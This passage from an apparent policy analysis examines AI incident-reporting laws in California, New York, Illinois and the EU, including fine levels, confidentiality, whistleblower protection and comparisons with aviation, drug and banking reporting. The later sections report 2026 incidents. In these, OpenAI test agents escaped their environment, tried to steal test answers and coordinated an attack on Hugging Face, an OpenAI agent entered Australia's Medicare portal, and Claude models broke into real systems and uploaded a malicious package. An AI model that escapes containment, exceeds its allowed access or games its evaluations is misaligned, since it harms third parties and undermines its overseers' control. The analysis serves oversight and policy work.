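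The formula also omits factors that make silence more attractive. An attorney general with limited staff may not sue over every violation, and a court may award much less than the maximum. If only half of discovered violations lead to a full fine, the fine has to double, from $200 million to $400 million, to deter silence equally. Executives may also care more about the certain drawbacks of reporting this week than about a possible penalty in several years.

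Together, these factors probably make the states' rules work better than a $1 million fine would on its own. But most of them depend on the withheld information coming out, so they do little to deter a company that expects to keep it secret.

### The case for low fines

Defenders of the American caps can argue that a fine may change what a company does even if it is smaller than the benefits of silence. Many companies obey the law because it is the law. Once a report is compulsory, the legal department asks for it, and an employee who objects to hiding an incident can point to a statute. Illinois also protects whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents and reasonably believe that the company has violated the act. Because failing to make a required report violates the act, these employees are protected even when nobody is in immediate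 danger. These effects do not depend on whether the fine is $1 million or $100 million.

High fines would also give a large developer even more reason to write a vague framework and avoid looking for incidents. A nervous company might instead report everything, which would make the serious cases harder to spot.

Low caps also make the state laws' fines fairer, because they limit the damage from an honest mistake. The laws' good-faith exemption covers false statements but not missing reports, so a developer that honestly concluded that a model's deception did not show "materially increased catastrophic risk" could still owe a fine if a court disagreed. The EU allows much larger fines but requires the Commission to show intent or negligence.

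Low fines were probably also among the concessions needed to pass the laws. The bill that tied fines to computing costs was vetoed, while Anthropic supported SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, which passed the House unanimously and which only five senators opposed, the Daily Herald reported. A state can still collect information under a weak law, and its legislature can raise the caps on fines later if companies ignore it. However, large companies may support a penalty that applies to them because they do not expect it to cost them much.

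These arguments are strongest for late, incomplete or mistaken reports, and much weaker when a company knows it must report an incident and decides not to. A legislature could cap fines at $1 million for ordinary failures and at a share of revenue for deliberate concealment. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a cap of 0.4% would reach the $200 million in the main example. The state would have to prove what the company knew, which is difficult without insiders or internal records, but an honest mistake would cost no more than it does now.

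## How should reports be handled so that companies report honestly?

Before a company files a frank report, its lawyers will want to know who can read it and whether anyone can use it against the company. California and New York keep incident reports from the public, but California's law gives developers no immunity for what they report, and New York's office must consider passing reports to the Attorney General.

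### From the portal to the annual summary

Developers in California file reports through an online portal that the public can also use, and both kinds of report are confidential, according to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires Cal OES to review every incident report from a developer but lets it decide whether to review those from the public. Only staff with "a specific need to know" may see developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

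The state's public-records law does not cover incident reports, internal-use summaries or reports from employees, so journalists cannot use it to obtain them. Officials must also "strongly consider" trade secrets before passing a report on, and must omit anything that would compromise them from any published summary.

Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but the clause that allows this does not mention internal-use summaries. If officials learned from a summary that an unreleased model was dangerous, they would have no express authority to send that summary to a federal agency. New York's office can share both kinds of document with other government bodies, and the New York State Senate's text keeps them exempt from the state's public-records law after they are shared.

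The EU decides case by case whether to make a report public. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets. Under the EU's general rules on access to documents, the Commission can also refuse a request if releasing the document would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

The public will get only summaries. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report that anonymises and aggregates the incidents it has reviewed. As CalMatters points out, Californians will not learn from it which models were involved. Cal OES had apparently published no summary by early December 2026, when the law did not yet require one. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and will also recommend changes to the RAISE Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible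 Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

Reports are hard to anonymize when the law covers only a handful of companies. Suppose Cal OES receives three reports in a year, one about a model that escaped during a cybersecurity test. If newspapers have covered only one such escape, readers can identify the unnamed developer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for AI agents, recommends replacing narrative with categories broad enough that each contains many reports. With only three reports, categories that broad would tell the public almost nothing.

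### Can the regulators use what they receive?

The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission gained its enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise that to 160 by 2030 (AI Founders, 2026, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*). AI Founders expects enforcement to depend on complaints until the team grows. In October, the Commission was still facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

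At 220 working days each, the unit's 36 people have 7,920 working days a year. If a thorough evaluation of one model takes six people three months, or 330 working days in all, the unit could evaluate about 24 models a year if it did nothing else. Tens of models may soon exceed the EU's computation threshold, and the staff also have to read frameworks, model reports and incident reports.

The American offices are newer. New York opened its registration portal only on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). SB 53 appropriated no money for reviewing reports, so California has to fund the work through its ordinary budget. Cal OES has experience coordinating the response to fires and earthquakes, which should help in an emergency, but judging whether a model deceived its developer takes different skills. According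 to the Carnegie study by Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide how to triage incident information.

More staff would not help if the evidence had been deleted. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep. Many developers delete records of their models' interactions fairly quickly, to save storage or protect users' privacy, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). A company that deletes its logs after 30 days could file a report in California on day 15 and have no logs left when an investigator asks for them three weeks later. A rule requiring companies to keep the relevant logs once the reporting period starts would cost little and would let officials check a short report against the evidence.

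### Sharing reports between states

An AI incident reported in New York may matter as much in Texas, which has no comparable law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, September 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Narayan is especially concerned with models that developers run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions.

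The proposal suits New York because the state's AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services. State banking supervisors already exchange confidential examination reports on banks that operate in several states, so they have secure systems and confidentiality agreements. The RAISE Act also authorizes the office to send reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities".

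California might not be able to join on the same terms, because its law permits sharing with "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own. New York cannot override another state's public-records law. If the receiving state's law doesn't exempt a report, a resident there might obtain it even though New York withheld it. New York would therefore need a binding confidentiality agreement or would have to limit what it sent. Developers may also write less in their reports if they expect fifty governments to read them. A sensible compromise would be to send every state a short warning and send the full report only to officials who need it to respond.

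### Immunity for pilots

Other industries have had decades to discover what makes people report. The five systems below differ in how they protect those who do.

| System | Who reports | Deadline | Protection | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff, voluntarily | 10 days, to qualify for immunity | Anonymity and limited immunity | About 100,000 reports a year |
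| US crash reports for automated vehicles | Manufacturers and operators | One day for serious crashes, extended to five in 2025 | Confidential treatment of some business information | 522 crashes in roughly the first ten months |
| US drug safety reports | Manufacturers; doctors and patients voluntarily | 15 days for serious, unexpected reactions | A report is not an admission that the drug caused harm | About two million reports a year |
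| EU data-breach notices | Organisations that handle personal data | 72 hours | Varies by country | 363 a day in the year to January 2025 |
| US suspicious-activity reports | Banks and other financial firms | 30 days, or 60 if there is no suspect | Secrecy and immunity from civil suits | 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year |

The aviation reporting system began after a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had reason to distrust an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took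 over handling the reports the following year.

NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before they add a pilot's report to a public database. The FAA may not use the report to punish the pilot unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, did not act deliberately and has no other violation in the past five years. NASA has received more than two million reports.

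Compulsory reporting can come with limited immunity, as it does in EU aviation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites Regulation 376/2014, which combines compulsory and voluntary reporting and removes identities from reports. Under the regulation's "just culture" principle, authorities punish gross negligence and wilful violations but not honest mistakes.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI once models are in use, points to aviation, which separates airlines, regulators and accident investigators. Without that separation, it argues, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. In California, the Attorney General can sue but a different office receives the reports, though no rule stops the Attorney General from using them. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives them directly.

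The comparison has a large flaw, because the pilot who reports is an individual whose career is at stake, while the AI laws put the duty on a company that may profit from silence. Removing names also hides the source of a report far less well when there are only about eight developers than when there are 100,000 reports. A closer equivalent would be a confidential channel for engineers at AI companies, run by a body that cannot fine anyone. An engineer could then describe a near miss without permission from the company's lawyers.

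### Cruise and the cost of an omission

The US rule on automated vehicles offers no immunity. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

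Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. A law firm hired by Cruise found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. Staff tried to show officials the full video at these meetings, but connection problems interrupted it, and nobody told the officials what they had missed.

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million. The company paid another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over a false report, and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, whereas General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. California's Department of Motor Vehicles hurt Cruise much more by suspending its driverless permits three weeks after the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though heavy losses and competition also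 contributed to that decision.

The department said it had heard about the dragging from another government agency, although Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the whole video. If the department was right, information sharing between agencies exposed the omission, which supports Narayan's proposal. The case gives less reason to expect fines to work, because the states that regulate frontier AI have no permit to suspend. The Cruise incident also had a victim, many witnesses and a video, all of which may be missing when a model deceives its developer's staff.

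Raw totals from the crash reports can also mislead. In the first batch, published by NHTSA in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes that involved driver-assistance systems. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they automatically sent it crash data, while some other manufacturers had to learn of crashes from customers. NHTSA warned against using the totals to compare companies. An AI developer that monitors its agents closely would face the same unfair comparison.

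### Missing reports and useless ones

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of side effects reported to authorities with estimates of how many had occurred. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%. Most of these systems relied on busy doctors, who had little to gain by reporting and often could not tell whether the drug or the illness had caused the reaction.

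A legal duty on drug manufacturers helps, but companies still send some reports late. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) examined about 1.6 million reports of serious and unexpected drug reactions, which US manufacturers had to send within 15 days. About 10% arrived late, and reports were more likely to be late if the patient had died. The study could not establish why, but companies may have needed longer to investigate deaths or may have wanted to delay bad news.

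Drug regulators can tolerate many missing reports because they look for patterns across the millions they receive. If a drug causes liver failure in 1,000 people and doctors report 6% of the cases, the regulator still has 60 reports. The theft of an AI model may produce only one report, and if the developer does not file it, the regulator cannot infer the theft from other reports. But a frontier developer can notice incidents more easily than a doctor can, because it can search its own logs.

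The EU's data-breach rule shows that many companies can meet a 72-hour reporting deadline. An organisation must notify the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It can supply missing details later. A survey by the law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 notices a day in the year to January 2025.

Authorities have fined companies for reporting late, but not heavily. The Dutch regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for a notice that was 22 days late. Ireland fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach, but only €11 million of that was for failing to notify and document it properly, and the rest was for poor data protection. The rule has also produced unnecessary reports. In the rule's first months, the UK's regulator found that about a third of callers to its breach helpline decided after talking to staff that they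 did not need to report. A similar helpline would suit AI incidents, because their definitions are much less familiar than that of a "personal data breach".

Banks have gone furthest towards reporting everything, because filing a pointless suspicious-activity report carries almost no risk for them. US law protects them from civil suits over these reports, and regulators can punish them severely for failing to file one. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over money-laundering failures that included thousands of unfiled reports.

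In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts described how, as fines rise, banks report more transactions they do not really suspect, and investigators find it harder to pick out the criminals. Beyond a certain point, a higher fine gives the government less useful information. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, found in a 2018 study of 19 banks that a median of 4% of reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement. That figure understates the reports' value, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that 72% of staff at six law-enforcement agencies had used reports filed under the same law in their investigations between 2015 and 2018.

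Frontier AI rules currently have the opposite problem, because they define reportable events narrowly and set small fines. But if a legislature required reports of all near misses and added fines on the scale of TD Bank's, developers could over-report as banks do, even though there are only a few of them, because they could have software file a report for every suspicious log entry. Keeping the list of reportable events short and fining companies only for concealment would reduce the incentive to over-report.

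### Few events and no common vocabulary

Aviation analysts and drug regulators can compare reports because they use standard terms. The US Food and Drug Administration codes side effects with an international medical dictionary. AI developers have no settled equivalent. If an agent hides its network traffic, one company might report it as deception and another as a software fault, and Cal OES could not meaningfully count the two reports together. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to VERIS, a shared vocabulary for describing security incidents, as a possible model.

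With so few companies and events, an AI agency should probably work more like a crash investigator than a drug regulator. It would obtain the logs for each serious case, examine it in depth and publish the technical cause. Other companies could then learn how to avoid the same failure, even if readers guessed the developer's name. The World Internet Conference found that post-incident review was one of the clearest gaps in the 24 countries it assessed.

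### Catching selective reports

Criminologists call crimes missing from official records the "dark figure". *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the term to AI incidents and gives an example of outsiders reducing it. Developers had disclosed no incident from before May 2026, but a dataset from the research group Transluce moved the earliest known activity by rogue agents from May to March, and possibly to November 2025. *Deviant Machines* argues that regulators also need a count of the cases that developers contained, because a record of failures alone cannot show how often safeguards work.

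Employees are the best source on what a company has left out of its reports. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employer may not retaliate against them for a disclosure if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a heavy burden, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

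Large developers must offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on any investigation. The developers must also share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter, which makes it harder for a director to claim ignorance later. An executive accused of wrongdoing does not receive the disclosure.

SB 53's whistleblower protection has gaps. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who is eligible. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government. But if a product engineer notices that a model is evading its monitors and the company has broken no law yet, the engineer is reporting only a danger, and SB 53 protects such reports only when they come from covered employees. The act also protects reports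 to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not to Cal OES or journalists.

In New York, whistleblowers have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects workers who report violations or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The EU has the widest protection. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered people, including contractors and job applicants, who report breaches of the AI Act. In some circumstances it also protects those who go to the press.

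Members of the public can report to Cal OES. Victims and outside researchers may spot harm that a developer has missed or ignored, but Cal OES does not have to read what they send. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.

An auditor can look for incidents that nobody has reported. Suppose a developer's monitors flag 10,000 events in a year, and an auditor examines 200 of them at random. If the company should have reported 2% of the events but didn't, the sample has a 98% chance (1 − 0.98^200) of including at least one of them. If it hid only one event, the chance is 2%. Random audits can therefore detect repeated under-reporting, but they will usually miss a single cover-up, so the state needs an informant to find one.

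The Illinois audits will cover the law's framework rules, so an auditor might not search the logs for missing reports. Other states may go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends wider incident reporting and compulsory independent verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. California has already passed a law to create a register of AI auditors and set standards for their independence. A proposed second RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

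### Should a report count as evidence against the company?

Supporters of immunity argue that a company will not report its mistakes to an agency that may punish it for them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* finds that uncertainty about liability can discourage full reporting, and *Beyond Training* cites a proposal to separate reports from liability under the AI Act. Immunity would also lower the fine needed to get companies to report. In the earlier example, cutting the cost of a report from $50 million to $20 million would lower that fine from $200 million to $80 million.

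Opponents reply that a company could escape responsibility by reporting its own misconduct, perhaps the day before a newspaper exposed it, and that victims might lose evidence they need in court. They also argue that since reporting is compulsory, the state should not have to offer anything in return. American companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, so a state may demand a report and then use it against the company. In EU competition law, the Commission can make a company supply incriminating facts but cannot force it to admit an infringement.

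Existing laws offer several compromises. German authorities cannot use a company's data-breach notice in proceedings to fine that company unless the company consents. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 bars federal and state agencies from taking enforcement action based on information obtained solely from a company's report. It also keeps the report out of court, but not the company's underlying records, so a victim could still obtain the logs and prove the same facts.

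The value of immunity to an AI developer depends on which kind of liability the legislature removes. Immunity from the American states' small fines would be worth little to a large company. Lawsuits by victims could cost far more, and California's public-records exemption would not necessarily stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its report. In the EU, immunity from regulators' fines would be worth more, because an incident report might reveal a failure to manage systemic risk, which can be fined up to 3% of turnover.

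The case for barring regulators from using a company's report against it is strongest when nobody has been hurt. The government might never hear of a near miss unless the company reports it, and there is no victim who needs the report as evidence. A legislature could protect prompt and complete reports of such events while still letting investigators examine the logs. Once someone has been injured, the authorities have other ways to learn what happened and the victim has a claim to the facts, so there is much less reason to protect the report. False or deliberately incomplete reports should get no protection in either case, so such a rule would not have helped Cruise, which was punished for what it left out.

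## What happened when the rules were tested in 2026?

In mid-2026, AI agents that developers were testing broke into the systems of companies, charities and governments. The public learned of the break-ins from one of the victims, the developers' posts and outside researchers. No report of these incidents under California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act has become public, and a California official said OpenAI did not have to report the best-known one.

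| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has breached its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic begins to disclose intrusions by its own models |
| 2 August | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
| 10 August | A Cal OES official tells a hearing that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable |
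| By 22 August | OpenAI calls on California to strengthen SB 53 |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests for information |
| September | Australia learns of a June breach by an OpenAI agent; the Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53; California subpoenas OpenAI |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the company announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had carried out a cyberattack on it from start to finish. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack came from its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, and for the test its researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

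The agents escaped the test environment and tried to steal the test answers. About 1,200 of them found a message board and about 700 joined the attack, Mission Local reported. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit in November. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

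No reporting deadline could have stopped this attack, because every deadline starts when the developer learns of the incident, and the attack was over before OpenAI knew. But a deadline could have affected how soon officials heard about it. If OpenAI discovered its models' role on 16 July and the incident was reportable everywhere, a 72-hour rule like New York's would have required a report by 19 July, the EU code's rule on serious cybersecurity breaches by 21 July, and California's 15-day rule by 31 July. OpenAI's public post appeared on 21 July, ten days before the Californian deadline would have fallen.

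California's deadline did not apply, however. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had been hurt, and the law's only clause that applies without harm covers models that deceive their own developer. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers the law's narrow scope a mistake.

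Snow's statement shows whether Cal OES thought a report was due, but not whether OpenAI voluntarily told the office anything or mentioned the attack in its quarterly summary of risks from internal use. Voluntary reports and quarterly summaries are both confidential, so outsiders cannot check.

A compulsory report would probably have added little in this case, because the attack was public knowledge within days and SB 53 requires only a short statement of what happened. But this attack had a victim that noticed it and went public. A developer that lost control of hundreds of agents without such a victim would have the same legal right to keep quiet.

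KQED reported that when OpenAI made its announcement, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data. Hugging Face may therefore have had its own duties under data-breach laws.

In September, Wiener and two other state lawmakers, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked the leading AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. They called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). All three states had already passed frontier AI laws, so the request suggests the lawmakers did not expect those laws to deal with the problem soon enough.

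### What the EU knew

OpenAI had a stronger duty to tell the EU. As a signatory of the Code of Practice, it had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. An attack by hundreds of agents on another company's servers probably counted as one.

Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a corporate blog post, reportedly also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint is weaker evidence of a missing report than it sounds, because he does not work for the AI Office, which may have received a confidential report that members of Parliament had not seen. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission is known to have clarified whether there was such a report.

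If OpenAI did miss the deadline, the AI Office could do little about it at the time, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 12 days after OpenAI's post.

The AI Office used its new powers three weeks later, when it sent its first requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. The more reliable date for the requests is 24 August, which comes from Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in their dealings with the office. Some accounts give 29 August, but that was a Saturday. Providers whose models pose systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55. The recipients' names are not public. OpenAI is very probably a provider of such models, but that does not establish that it received a request.

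The AI Office titled each letter "Simple request for information". Mätzler takes the letters as a sign that the office now expects providers to have their documentation ready, to have appointed a representative, and to have signed the code or found another way to comply. The letters therefore look more like a general check on the industry than an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Still, the office could question many companies at once without first suspecting any of them. Cal OES has no such power, and California's Attorney General did not subpoena OpenAI until the end of September.

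### The breach in Australia

In June, an OpenAI agent entered a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI says it learned of this in August, and the government found out in September, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system database* (2026). The breach was one of at least four on Australian government websites. Another OpenAI agent had entered a research database of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau.

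Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the Medicare breach "unacceptable" and raised it with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI said the breach was unintentional and had not compromised any private information. California's complaint mentions attacks on foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". This does not contradict OpenAI's statement, because an agent can enter a database without reading every record in it.

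No Australian law specifically required an AI developer to report what its agents had done. New Australian rules require companies to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, but such rules normally bind the organisation that suffers the intrusion. Officials are now considering a similar duty for AI companies.

SB 53 would not have required a report, because the breach injured nobody and OpenAI has not described any deception of its own staff. The argument for a report is stronger under the EU code, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches and does not expressly require the victim to be in Europe. But a report to the AI Office might not have reached the Australian government.

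The Medicare case shows the limits of short deadlines more clearly than the Hugging Face attack does. OpenAI took about two months to notice the breach, and then more time to tell Australia. A 72-hour deadline could have shortened only the second delay. To shorten the first, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents, or at least to search their records once they learn of a similar incident. OpenAI seems to have found the Medicare breach through such a search, since it learned of the breach in the month after the Hugging Face attack became public.

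### Anthropic's disclosures

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

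Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Without deception or injuries, none of SB 53's clauses applies, so the company's duty to report depended on its own investigation of its own models. Nothing suggests that its conclusion is wrong, and it published unflattering details it could have withheld, but a less candid developer could reach the same conclusion in private and never have to defend it.

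The malicious package may have been reportable in the EU as a serious cybersecurity breach, because other people's software can download and run whatever is in a public repository. Anthropic has also signed the code of practice, but as with OpenAI, it is hard to establish whether the company filed a report.

The UK government's testers reported another case, which is not among the four. Britain has no law like SB 53, but its officials learned something about a frontier model's behaviour by testing it themselves. A government that tests models depends less on what developers notice and choose to disclose, though it can test only the models it can access.

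### OpenAI's proposal to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it became law. A month after its announcement about Hugging Face, the company said that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

According to the digital-wallet company Cobo's summary of its statement, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models for possible serious incidents during training or evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

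The first proposal, a duty to monitor, would reduce the advantage that SB 53 gives to companies that do not look for incidents. OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

Neither of OpenAI's proposals would change the list of reportable incidents or the penalty cap. Even if OpenAI's monitors had caught the agents in the first minute of the attack on Hugging Face, the company would still have had no duty to tell Cal OES. Governor Newsom's office recommends wider incident reporting, which would go further than OpenAI's proposals.

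OpenAI had its own reasons to speak up. Its reputation had suffered, and a new rule that binds every large developer disadvantages it less than one that binds it alone. It was also about to release a model that it considered more dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company's next model, Astra, had crossed a threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and that OpenAI had paused some internal work on it until security improved. OpenAI announced this before the release. A government would want that kind of early warning from a disclosure law, but SB 53 does not require it.

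### The Midas Project's allegation

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The accusation, which *Fortune* published on 14 September, concerns promises OpenAI made in its own safety framework.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document the law requires, in May. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework promises an assessment of each new model in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In each area, OpenAI will assign the model to one of three risk tiers, which determine the safeguards it needs.

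OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these models do not mention the tiers. They assess the models against an older document, the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for cyberattack risk.

OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks, and said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". On this view, the newer document is a guide for regulators and does not add a second set of tests.

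That answer is more convincing for cyberattacks than for loss of control. For cyberattacks, OpenAI can say that it did what it promised in substance, under a different label. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so OpenAI has no published substitute in that area. OpenAI's agents had also just demonstrated the danger of loss of control at Hugging Face.

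The system cards show only that OpenAI did not publish the tiers. If it never assigned them, it broke its framework, and if it assigned them internally, it may have left required summaries of its risk assessments out of its public reports. OpenAI may have a defence in either case because harmful manipulation and loss of control can fall short of what SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The duty to follow a framework may still apply to these risks, but no court has ruled on how far that duty extends.

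An earlier dispute was also about wording. In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and said that a statement in its safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the Preparedness Framework, according to Fortune (2026). Officials would not say whether they were investigating.

OpenAI could be fined at most $3 million for three violations, and by early December California had announced no penalty over either allegation. The episode is still the best evidence from 2026 that requiring developers to publish documents can work. A small non-profit found an apparent gap within months by comparing two sets of public documents. It did not need a leak or a subpoena, and nobody had to be harmed first. Outsiders cannot check incident reports this way because the reports are secret.

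### From investigation to lawsuit

Several states reacted to the Hugging Face attack before California sued. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Pennsylvania has no law like SB 53, so it could not cite a report that OpenAI was legally required to give it.

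California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation by early September. Bonta said the office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" and was watching whether AI companies complied with state law on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Under an agreement with Bonta from its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI must have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model.

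The California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had served a subpoena at the end of September. The office was not satisfied with the answers. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

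The state filed suit in San Francisco on 16 November. The complaint's title page names two legal bases:

- **The Unfair Competition Law**, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public when it said that it tested its models securely and monitored them closely.
- **Public nuisance**, an old doctrine against conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the public. Here the state objects to the testing itself, which it says endangers any computer connected to the internet.

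SB 53 is not among them, and the state did not sue for the penalties that SB 53 provides. The state could still try to bring SB 53 into the case, because a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a violation of another statute.

The choice is understandable because Cal OES had already said the attack was not reportable, so a claim over a missing report would have been weak from the start. The older laws also cover misleading statements about ordinary security, which SB 53's narrower ban on false statements does not. And they let the state ask a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine.

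The complaint comes closest to SB 53 where it alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which would violate the law if those policies were part of the company's published framework. But the state uses the allegation to argue that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. If the court decides the case on that basis, companies will still not know what counts as breaking a framework, or when a model's deception shows "materially increased" risk.

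*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, repayment of profits and $2,500 per violation. Some news reports mention damages, but the complaint's title refers to civil penalties and other relief. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. If the court counted misleading communications, as in the Johnson & Johnson case, the total could be far higher. The about 242,000 violations in that case would come to roughly $604 million at $2,500 each.

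### What the investigation brought out

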